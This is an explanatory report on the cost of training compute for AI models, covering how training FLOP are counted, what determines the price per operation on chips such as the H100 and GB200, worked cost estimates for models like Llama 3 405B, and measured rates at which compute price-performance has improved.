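# The cost of training compute: how fast it falls and whether new kinds of chip could change the rate

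## Training compute and what determines its price

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial-intelligence model. Developers pay for it by buying or renting specialised chips, along with the servers, electricity and buildings those chips need. The price of each operation has fallen for decades, but leading models have become more expensive to train because the number of operations has grown faster than the price has fallen. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, and that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 each year. (A frontier model is one among the most capable, or the most compute-intensive, at its release.) The rate at which operations get cheaper therefore strongly affects what such a model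 costs and who can pay for it. Some engineers hope to make the price fall faster with chips that compute using analogue currents or light.

### Counting the operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in floating-point format, which resembles scientific notation and can represent both very large and very small values. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. This unit is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed.

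A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), four tokens make about three English words. The compute needed to train a language model depends almost entirely on how many parameters it has and how many tokens it trains on.

For every token, the computer first runs a forward pass, which produces the model's prediction. Each parameter multiplies one input, and the computer adds the product to a running sum: two operations. Then comes the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. At each layer of the model it has to find how the error varies with the layer's inputs, since the layer before needs that result for its own calculation, and also how the error varies with the layer's own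 parameters. Each of these costs another two operations per parameter, as *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, sets out. The total is six, and so

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

For example, Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) gives its training set as 15 trillion tokens. The rule yields 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), states a compute budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A high-end consumer graphics card running at full speed would need around 35,000 years to perform that many operations.

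The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the ones before it. The computation attention needs grows with the length of the text as well as the size of the model. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, gives it as 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the length of the text in tokens, d the width of the model and L its number of layers. For Llama 3 405B, with texts of 8,192 tokens, a width of 16,384 and 126 layers, attention adds about 4% and brings the total to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A match this close is partly luck, since 15 trillion is a rounded figure. Attention adds a larger percentage in smaller models. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), a fuller count for two models of 7 and 13 billion parameters was 12% and 13% higher than the rule's estimate.

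A much larger error results if N includes all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them for any one token. N has to be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the rule would overstate the compute about thirtyfold.

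The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend the same formula for some large language models, citing *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. For the models it regards as riskiest, it counts fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data as training compute, but not evaluations or exploratory experiments that contributed only to the researchers' knowledge.

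### The chip and what surrounds it

Nearly all of this arithmetic runs on AI chips, processors that perform many multiplications and additions at once. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* divides the supply chain into three parts. Logic dies are the pieces of silicon whose transistors do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacked memory chips beside the logic that supply it with data; without HBM, the arithmetic circuits would be idle much of the time. Advanced packaging joins logic and memory on a common base. The memory is the most expensive component, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the leading logic dies, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory.

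A frontier training run needs thousands of these chips working as one machine. For Llama 3 405B, Meta put eight Nvidia H100 chips and two ordinary processors in each server, and two servers in each rack. It linked 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 chips, and eight pods into a cluster of about 24,000. The run used up to 16,000 of those chips. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so the network is a substantial part of the machine. The machine also needs storage, cooling, power delivery, a building and land, all of which Epoch AI excludes when it estimates what a chip costs to produce.

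*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the hardware and energy costs of frontier training runs. On average, the AI chips accounted for 44%, the rest of the server for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. The breakdown excludes the cost of the building. If the chips were free and everything else stayed the same, these costs would fall by less than half.

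### Peak speed and useful speed

The peak speed that manufacturers quote for a chip depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, BF16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but it also allows smaller circuits and leaves less data to move. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. Training works surprisingly well at lower precision, and developers have moved from 32 bits towards 8 or 4.

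The price of a FLOP depends on the number format, so comparing two prices requires knowing the format behind each. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer who switches from BF16 to FP8 gets cheaper operations without buying a new chip. Others adjust for precision. Epoch AI, for example, multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score in both formats.

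No training run reaches the peak. Chips wait for data from memory and for results from other chips, and the share of peak speed that goes into useful operations is the utilisation. The European Commission builds it into a second way of estimating training compute, for cases where the developer knows the hardware better than the model:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation.

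One of its examples is a model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Meta measured utilization of 38% to 43% on Llama 3 405B. Utilization was lowest when training on very long texts, which required more communication between chips. Meta reported 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip for its main configuration of 16,384 chips. At that rate, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 67 days without interruptions, but runs of that size are interrupted often.

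Better software can raise utilisation substantially. Patel and Nishball reported benchmarks in which 128 H100s trained a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. Between January and December 2024, Nvidia's software improvements alone raised BF16 utilisation from 34% to 54% on identical chips. FP8 utilisation reached only 39.5%. Since the specified peak for FP8 is about twice that for BF16, FP8 delivered roughly one and a half times as many useful operations per second.

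### What "the price" can refer to

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines price-performance as the calculations per second a GPU provides for each inflation-adjusted dollar spent on it. A newer chip can cost much more than an older one and still have better price-performance. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, about six times as much as the P100, which cost $5,700 in 2016, but by Epoch AI's figures the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

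A chip's speed per dollar of purchase price isn't enough to determine dollars per FLOP, which also depends on how many hours the owner runs the chip and at what utilisation. People also quote several different prices for compute, and these can differ by a factor of twenty for the same training run.

Acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the hardware a run needs. Amortised cost is the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up. To estimate it, Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose value at the rate at which newer ones offer better price-performance, or 28% in the first year. A 90-day run on new hardware then uses up about 8% of the purchase price, leaving the rest of the value for later jobs. For GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, they put the acquisition cost at $800 million and the amortised cost, with energy, at $40 million. A company that wants to enter the field without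 renting hardware needs roughly the acquisition cost, but the amortised cost is a better guide to the resources used to train the model.

Ownership cost spreads the cost of hardware, power and the data centre over the hours a chip works, without a rental margin. Patel and Nishball used $1.42 an hour for an H100 in 2025. *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, from their firm SemiAnalysis, gives July 2026 figures of $1.17 for an H100 owned by a large cloud company and $1.86 for the GB200, a newer and faster Nvidia chip. Rental price is what a customer pays per hour, including the provider's profit. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on public rental prices were on average about twice their amortised estimates. They regard the rental figures as too high for frontier models, because the developers mostly own their chips or rent them under private agreements.

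These prices usually refer to the final, successful training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of that run, including experiments and failed attempts. For the four models they studied in detail, research staff costs, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of total development cost.

### From dollars to operations, and from operations to performance

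*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses two functions to relate investment to a trained model's performance. Hardware price-performance converts an investment i, in dollars, into a compute budget b, in operations: b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency converts the compute budget into performance p, such as accuracy on a test: p = f_a(b). Combining the two gives p = f_a(f_h(i)).

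Headlines about the falling cost of AI tend to mix the two. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold in four years. They also report that the price-performance of AI hardware doubled about every two years, which amounts to a fourfold improvement over the same period. The remaining factor of roughly fifty came from better algorithms and whatever else changed.

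The price of compute is the dollar cost of each operation. A training method that needs half the operations halves the cost of training a model but does not change the price per FLOP. Better utilisation does lower the price of a useful FLOP, even when it comes from software. Lower-precision number formats involve both hardware and training methods, since chip designers have to build the faster circuits and researchers have to find ways of training that still work at lower precision.

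### Growth rates, doubling times and Moore's law

Some writers give the improvement in price-performance as a yearly percentage and others as a doubling time. A quantity that grows by a share g each year is (1 + g)ᵀ times as large after T years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

Epoch AI has found that leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year. In a later analysis, it found that the average dollar spent on chips has bought 49% more compute each year since 2023. At 30% a year, the compute a dollar buys doubles in 2.6 years (0.693 / 0.262), and at 49% it doubles in 1.7 years (0.693 / 0.399).

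| Yearly growth in price-performance | Doubling time | Yearly fall in cost per operation | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 years | 23% | 14 times |
| 41% | 2.0 years | 29% | 32 times |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 33% | 54 times |

When price-performance rises, the cost of each operation falls by a smaller percentage. If a dollar buys 49% more computation, each operation costs 1/1.49 of what it did, or 33% less. A modest gap between two annual rates can compound to a nearly fourfold difference over ten years.

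Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that chipmakers have repeatedly fit about twice as many transistors into the same area of silicon. Most people associate it with a doubling every two years. No physical principle guarantees that the trend will continue.

Moore's law describes transistor density, not price. If density doubles but a finished wafer of silicon also costs twice as much, each transistor costs the same as before. Designers still have to turn extra transistors into useful arithmetic, and the buyer also pays for memory, packaging and networking, whose costs need not follow logic density. Epoch AI found that the price-performance of top GPUs took 2.95 years to double, compared with the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

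The price of a chip also depends on the seller's profit. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100. Part of that gap exists because Google pays its manufacturing partners for a chip it designed itself, while the buyer of an H100 also pays Nvidia's margin.

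## Calculating what a training operation costs

A chip's time has an hourly price, and in an hour the chip performs some number of useful operations. Dividing the price by that number gives the cost of an operation:

dollars per FLOP = hourly chip cost / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600).

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula to calculate the dollar cost of training published models.

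An H100 has a BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At 54% utilisation, which Patel and Nishball reported for late-2024 software, it performs 534 trillion useful operations a second, or 1.92 × 10¹⁸ an hour. They put the cost of owning the chip at $1.42 an hour, so one operation costs 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ dollars. Costs are easier to compare when quoted for a large batch of operations. At this rate, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7.4 million and 10²⁶ FLOP about $74 million.

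A developer who rents chips pays more. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At that price, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $12 million and 10²⁶ about $122 million.

The formula only multiplies and divides, so an error in any input changes the answer by the same factor. If the true utilisation is half what the forecaster assumed, the true cost is double. Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation than Patel and Nishball measured, mostly between 15% and 35% for the main phase of training, and hourly prices mostly between $1.50 and $3.00. Within these ranges, 10²⁵ FLOP costs from $12 million, at the highest utilisation and lowest price, to $56 million, at the lowest utilisation and highest price. They were cautious because they were studying Chinese companies and assumed H800 chips, which have the H100's peak speed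 but slower memory and slower connections to other chips. They assume still lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which the model must generate a lot of text to learn from.

### Checking the sum against real models

Patel and Nishball estimated the cost of training Llama 3 405B from a benchmark in which 2,304 H100s trained the model in BF16. They found a cost of $1.95 per million tokens and multiplied it by the 15 trillion tokens in the training set to get $29.1 million. Applying the formula to Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives $28.1 million, which is within 4% of their estimate. Since both calculations assume $1.42 per H100-hour and about 54% utilisation, the agreement confirms the arithmetic but not those inputs.

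These assumptions were somewhat optimistic for Meta's own run. Meta reached about 41% utilisation in the main phase, and at that rate the same operations cost $37 million. The $29.1 million is closer to what a company with better software would have spent to repeat the run at 2025 prices. Patel and Nishball note that the price of an H100 server had fallen over the previous 18 months to around $190,000.

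Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 allow a rougher check. According to a note on Willison's blog (2025), Anthropic said that training the model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". If the cost was $30 million, the formula implies 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the H100 ownership cost and 2.5 × 10²⁵ at the rental price. Both results are consistent with Anthropic's statement, but a fairly wide range of other assumptions would be too.

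Patel and Nishball measure cost per token, which is convenient for anyone planning to train a particular model but doesn't apply to models of other sizes. By their figures, training on a token costs 5.4 times as much for Llama 3 405B as for the 70-billion-parameter version. Measuring cost per operation removes most of that difference.

### Repeating the sum for newer chips

The table below uses ownership costs from July 2026. The H100 and GB200 prices are those given earlier. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* lists the GB300, which is from the same Nvidia Blackwell generation as the GB200, at $2.31 an hour. NVIDIA's *Performance* lists the speed each chip reached when training Llama 3.1 405B. This measured speed replaces the product of peak speed and utilisation in the formula, which removes one possible source of error.

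| Chip and number format | Ownership cost per hour | Achieved speed, trillion FLOP/s | Cost of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 (54% of peak) | $1.17 | 534 | $6.1 million |
| H100, FP8 | $1.17 | 822 | $4.0 million |
| GB200, FP8 | $1.86 | 2,129 | $2.4 million |
| GB300, FP8 | $2.31 | 2,646 | $2.4 million |
| GB200, FP4 | $1.86 | 2,944 | $1.8 million |
| GB300, FP4 | $2.31 | 3,575 | $1.8 million |

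In FP8, the GB200 is 2.6 times as fast as the H100 and costs 1.6 times as much per hour, so each operation costs about 39% less. An operation on the GB200 in FP8 costs 60% less than one on the H100 in BF16, but part of that saving comes from the change of number format, which is also possible on the H100. The GB300 is 24% faster than the GB200 and 24% more expensive, so an operation costs the same on both.

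At the GB200's FP8 rate, the operations that went into Llama 3 405B would cost about $9 million. That figure is favourable because Nvidia tuned these benchmarks itself and ran the Blackwell ones on only 256 chips. A long run on many thousands of chips loses time to failures, and the owner still pays for the idle hours. Losing a tenth of the hours raises the cost per useful operation by 11%. When Patel and Nishball wrote in August 2025, nobody had completed a large training run on the GB200's rack-scale system, partly because the copper connections between its chips were unreliable.

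The cost also depends on the type of model. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, unlike Llama. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,048 trillion FLOP/s per GB200 and 368 trillion per H100 when training it in 8-bit formats. At the July 2026 ownership costs, 10²⁵ FLOP costs $4.9 million on the GB200 and $8.8 million on the H100, roughly double the cost for Llama on the same chips. Nvidia's more recent benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 reports 1,292 trillion FLOP/s per GB200, which lowers the cost on that chip to $4.0 million.

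Each operation costs more for DeepSeek-V3 than for Llama because the chips spend more time passing tokens to whichever chips hold the right experts. DeepSeek-V3 is still cheaper to train per token because it needs far fewer operations. Dividing operations per second by tokens per second in Nvidia's benchmarks gives about 0.26 trillion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.5 trillion for Llama. On a GB200, a million training tokens cost about 10 cents for DeepSeek-V3 and 61 cents for Llama.

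The connections between chips can change the cost of training even when the chips are nearly the same. The B300 and GB300 have nearly the same processor and hourly ownership cost ($2.26 and $2.31). In Nvidia's benchmarks, the B300 trained DeepSeek-V3 at 920 trillion FLOP/s and the GB300 at 1,648 trillion, so each operation cost about 75% more on the B300. A B300 server connects eight chips by NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that anything sent beyond those eight has to cross the network between servers. The GB300 rack that SemiAnalysis priced connects 72 chips this way. A single utilisation figure for "Blackwell" would not show this difference, so a forecaster should look for a speed measured on a similar model and system.

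### Three ways to cost a training run

The hourly chip cost used so far comes from SemiAnalysis. Cottier and colleagues show how to calculate it from purchase prices, and they compare the result with estimates from two other methods that measure different things.

Their preferred method for a final training run is amortised hardware plus energy. It begins with the acquisition cost per chip, including a share of the server and network. Where only the price of the bare chip is available, they multiply by 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network, which roughly doubles it. Next they reduce the value of hardware that is no longer new when training starts:

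start value = acquisition cost / exp(age in years × r × ln 10).

Here r is 0.14, the number of powers of ten by which they assume price-performance improves each year. The run then uses up some of the remaining value:

amortised cost ≈ start value × (chip-hours / 8,760) × r × ln 10.

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and r × ln 10 is 0.32. The calculation approximates an exponential decline with a straight line. Over a full year it gives a decline of 32% instead of the exact 28%, but most training runs are short enough for the difference to be small.

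For example, Patel and Nishball put the full up-front cost of an eight-chip H100 server at $250,000, including storage and networking, or $31,250 per chip. By the formula, a new chip costs about $1.15 per hour (0.32 × $31,250 / 8,760), and a year-old chip costs 83 cents.

Cottier and colleagues then add the cost of energy. They multiply the electricity price by the server's rated power, by the share of that power it draws on average (75% for GPUs), by an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and by the chip-hours. With a 10% allowance and electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 rated at 700 watts uses about 5 cents of electricity an hour, and the rest of the server adds to that. The total for a new chip is somewhat over $1.20 an hour, compared with Patel and Nishball's $1.42. It makes sense that the first figure is lower, because Cottier and colleagues leave out the building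 and its staff.

The shares of hardware and energy costs given earlier come from this method, and the split between chips, servers and network is approximate. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the network was always 19% of the hardware cost, and based the servers' share on three comparisons of a full Nvidia server's price with the price of its chips. Google's chips were harder to price because Google doesn't sell them. For the TPU v4, the researchers estimated a manufacturing cost of $2,203 and an equivalent market price of $12,119, and used the geometric mean, about $5,200.

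Epoch AI has since modelled the cost of a whole data centre with one gigawatt of GB200 computing equipment. Owning the site costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* attributes 60% of this to servers, and puts the up-front cost at $38 billion and operating costs at only $0.9 billion a year. Because so much of the money is spent up front, the annual cost depends heavily on how long the equipment stays useful. It rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Every hourly ownership cost relies on a similar assumption, which is usually unstated.

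The second method multiplies chip-hours by a cloud rental price. It requires far less information than the first and is the right method for developers who rent their chips. Cottier and colleagues matched each model to its likely cloud provider and to a date about two months before training began. By default they used the price for a three-year commitment, because the quotes they requested from providers were often well below the public list prices. The method overstates costs for companies that own their chips, but it is more reliable for measuring growth, because rental prices and amortised costs implied almost the same yearly rise in the cost of frontier models.

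Their third method covers the full development of a model. It scales up the compute to include experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, and adds the cost of staff. The median multiplier for compute is 2.2, but the evidence for it is thin. Smaller versions of GPT-3 alone used at least 14% as much compute as the main run. The developers of Meta's OPT-175B put total cost at about twice that of their largest run. BLOOM, an open research project, spent around 63% of its compute on smaller models. For staff, Cottier and colleagues started from the contributors listed in each model's report. They estimated that a typical contributor spent 20% of their time on the model and cost $330,000 a year including equity. This is the method to use for estimating what it cost to create a model, but staff costs are so uncertain that they don't recommend it as a default.

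The cost of GPT-4 depends heavily on what is counted. The final run cost $40 million, the amortised hardware for the whole development cost $90 million, and buying the machine cost $800 million. Hardware made up between 47% and 64% of total development cost in the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied, so GPT-4 as a project probably cost between $140 million and $190 million.

Cottier and colleagues consider their estimates of acquisition cost accurate to within a factor of two for models trained on GPUs, and their estimates of amortised cost to within a factor of three or four. They found only two models with enough public information to test the estimates. OPT-175B's training log records $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million; the rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, the project's grant and the final run's share of the project's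 energy use imply a cost of about $1.2 million; the rental method gave $2 million and the amortised method $0.8 million. These results don't show which method is more accurate, and two models from 2022 are a weak basis for judging estimates of today's much larger runs.

### Where estimates go wrong

The most common mistake is to use a chip's peak speed in the formula and ignore utilisation. For the H100 at $1.42 an hour, this gives $4.0 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over half the $7.4 million calculated above. At Meta's 41% utilisation, the true cost would be 2.4 times the $4.0 million estimate.

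Another mistake is to combine a chip's peak speed with a utilisation measured against a different peak. Nvidia's chips can skip half the multiplications when two of every four parameters are zero, and the advertised speed often includes this gain. For the H100 in BF16, this "sparse" peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, double the "dense" peak of 989 trillion, which is the most that ordinary training can use. A training run with a utilisation of 54% against the dense peak has a utilisation of 27% against the sparse one, and either pair gives the right cost. Combining the sparse peak with the 54% figure halves the estimate.

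Number formats cause the same problem. *Supercharging Olmo-core* gives utilisation relative to the B300's dense BF16 peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. On that basis, Nvidia's FP8 result for the GB300, 2,646 trillion FLOP/s, would be a utilisation of more than 100%. The Olmo-core figures also use the fastest rate observed in each configuration, which is useful for comparing software but too high for budgeting a run that lasts months.

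Advertised rental prices can be a poor guide to what customers pay. According to SemiAnalysis, most rentals run for six months or longer under privately negotiated contracts, and posted prices often change only after contract prices have. In mid-October 2026 an index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At 54% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $14 million at the transaction price and $18 million at the advertised price. Short-term prices can be even less reliable. In early 2026 some customers paid Amazon $14 an hour for a B200, a Blackwell chip that SemiAnalysis later estimated costs $1.73 an hour to own.

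DeepSeek's figure of about $5 million per training run led many people to conclude mistakenly that a frontier model could be developed for that sum. Patel and Nishball quote it beside their figure of $29.1 million for Llama 3 405B. They stress that such costs cover a single successful run and exclude the earlier experiments and the researchers' pay. $5 million is quite plausible for the final run, given how few operations a mixture-of-experts model needs per token.

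Estimates differ on how much to add for compute used outside the final run. Cottier and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 4 times the final run would put the compute for developing DeepSeek's model at $6 million to $20 million. Denain and Wu compared final runs with companies' total spending on research and development compute and found a wider gap. Final runs of released models took 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. If DeepSeek's share was similar, a $5 million run would imply total spending of $22 million to $52 million on research and development compute.

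The company-wide totals include basic research, synthetic data and models that were never released, so they cover more than the cost of one model. They are also measured in dollars, and because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, experiments make up a larger share of the spending than of the operations. The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from a single video model whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess within a factor of ten. Still, the larger totals are the better guide for a company deciding whether it can afford to compete, because it will have to pay for failed experiments too, unless it can learn from someone else's.

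## Measuring how fast the cost has fallen

Using the previous section's formula to measure how fast the cost of an operation falls would require the hourly ownership cost and utilisation of many chips over many years, and nobody has published these figures for most older chips. Researchers therefore use a simpler ratio, a chip's peak speed divided by its purchase price. This price-performance rises at the same rate as useful operations per dollar as long as utilisation, running costs and the working life of the hardware stay about the same, but sometimes they change. In 2024, for example, Nvidia's software improvements made each useful BF16 operation on an H100 37% cheaper without changing the chip's peak speed.

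### From a list of chips to a yearly rate

A researcher first has to choose which chips to include, what counts as their price, how to measure their performance, which index to use for inflation and how much weight to give each chip. These choices explain most of the disagreement between published rates. The rest is ordinary statistics. If price-performance grows by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so researchers fit

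ln(price-performance) = a + b × t,

where t is the date in years. The slope b gives a yearly growth of eᵇ − 1 and a doubling time of ln 2 / b.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, applied this method to GPUs that Nvidia released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. They listed 102 and found launch prices for 68. They did not adjust prices for inflation, measured peak speed separately for each number format, and counted each GPU once, however many Nvidia sold. Speed per dollar grew 41% a year in FP16, a 16-bit format like BF16, which corresponds to a slope of 0.34 and a doubling time of two years. In FP32 it grew 31% a year. Speed per dollar grew even though launch prices rose about 15% a year over the same period.

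If the slope b is uncertain by s, the growth rate is uncertain by eᵇ × s and the doubling time by s × ln 2 / b². With a slope of 0.34, an error of 0.02 changes the growth rate by about 3 percentage points and the doubling time by about six weeks. Prices are a more serious source of error. Nvidia usually announces no official price for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own, so a "launch price" is partly an estimate.

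### What the average dollar has bought since 2023

In August 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that weights chips by how much buyers spent on them. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter,

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold).

This is the same as averaging the chips' individual performance per dollar, with each chip's share of spending as its weight.

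Epoch AI adjusts a chip's performance for precision by multiplying its peak speed by the number of bits in the number format. For an H100 in BF16, that is 989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits, or 1.58 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At the 2025 price of $26,000, this comes to 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar. Epoch AI expresses every other chip's performance per dollar relative to that figure. In the last quarter of 2025, the GB300 accounted for 53% of spending and offered 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, while the GB200 accounted for 26% and offered 1.76 times. Across all chips, the average dollar bought 2.32 times as much performance as it would have if spent on H100s.

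Applying the formula to Epoch AI's sales figures gives these averages for all twelve quarters, where 1 is an H100 at its 2025 price:

| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 2024 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 2025 | 1.60 | 1.96 | 2.27 | 2.32 |

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these numbers gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. This is Epoch AI's headline result, and it uses constant 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, growth is 45% a year.

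Each year's improvement differed considerably from the average. By Epoch AI's estimate, price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. Chips bought in 2024 were 23% better value than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91% better value than those bought in 2024. Growth was uneven because average price-performance changes mainly when buyers switch to a different chip. Epoch AI uses one price for most chips throughout, and lowers the H100's only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Until the autumn of 2024, most of the money went to the H100 and the similar H200. Blackwell chips then rose from zero to 79% of spending in five quarters.

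A smaller part of the rise came from Nvidia's H20 leaving the market. Nvidia made the chip mainly for export to China under American restrictions, and it offered less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The H20 accounted for about a tenth of spending in early 2025 and none by the end of the year. Without it, average performance per dollar would have been 9% higher in the first quarter of 2025, and the rise over the rest of the year would have been correspondingly smaller.

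So the 49% estimate comes from three years of data, which include one major change of chip generation. Epoch AI calculated the confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means refitting the line to many random resamples of the data. The interval reflects how far the quarterly figures scatter around the line, but not how often new generations will arrive or how good they will be, which are larger uncertainties for a forecaster.

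### How much the end points matter

Epoch AI also gives the values at each end of the series: about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025. Many people would calculate the growth rate directly from these. The second is 2.5 times the first, and the quarters are 2.75 years apart, so

2.5^(1/2.75) − 1 ≈ 0.40,

or 40% a year. The doubling time becomes 2.1 years instead of 1.7. Over five years, growth of 40% multiplies what a dollar buys by 5.4, and growth of 49% multiplies it by 7.3.

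Both calculations are correct. The fitted line triples, from 0.71 to 2.14 on the table's scale. The actual value for the first quarter of 2023 was 0.92, 29% above the line, while the value for the last quarter was only 9% above it. The end-point calculation ignores the ten quarters in between, so the high starting value lowers its rate. Starting one quarter later raises that rate from 40% to 48%.

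The first quarter of 2023 was also unusual. Buyers spent only $3.8 billion on the chips in the data, compared with $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and almost a third of that $3.8 billion went to a mixed group that includes Google's TPUs and had unusually good performance per dollar. The fitted line is less sensitive to such a quarter and summarizes the trend better. But a dollar still bought 2.5 times as much performance at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023.

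### Longer series give slower growth

Most estimates that cover more years are closer to 30%. One is Epoch AI's 30% figure for leading data-centre chips, mentioned earlier. Epoch AI calculated the price per GPU by dividing the release price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia DGX server by eight, so the figure includes a share of the rest of the server and its internal connections. Epoch AI adjusts for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry, whereas the spending-weighted estimate uses consumer prices.

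Performance per dollar has risen at nearly the same rate for whole supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers systems that were among the world's ten fastest for AI when they opened, from 2019 to early 2025. Their 16-bit performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and their hardware cost by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar rose about 32% a year. The agreement with Epoch AI's series is encouraging, but the two estimates are not fully independent because the paper uses chip data from Epoch AI. The paper's data also end before Blackwell had much effect. The largest system it covers, xAI's Colossus, ran on H100s and H200s.

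In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI analysed 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Most were ordinary graphics cards, and the main analysis measured their speed in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32). Speed per dollar grew 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Among 26 GPUs that researchers had used for machine learning, it grew 40% a year, doubling every 2.07 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu didn't think this showed faster technical progress. Laboratories may have started spending more on better GPUs, and the confidence interval for this small group, 1.54 to 3.13 years, includes the 2.46 years found for all the GPUs.

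They also looked at the GPU with the most speed per dollar in each month. For these GPUs, speed per dollar doubled every 2.95 years, the figure mentioned earlier, or grew 26% a year. The difference from the general rate was statistically significant. Overall, they concluded that speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years.

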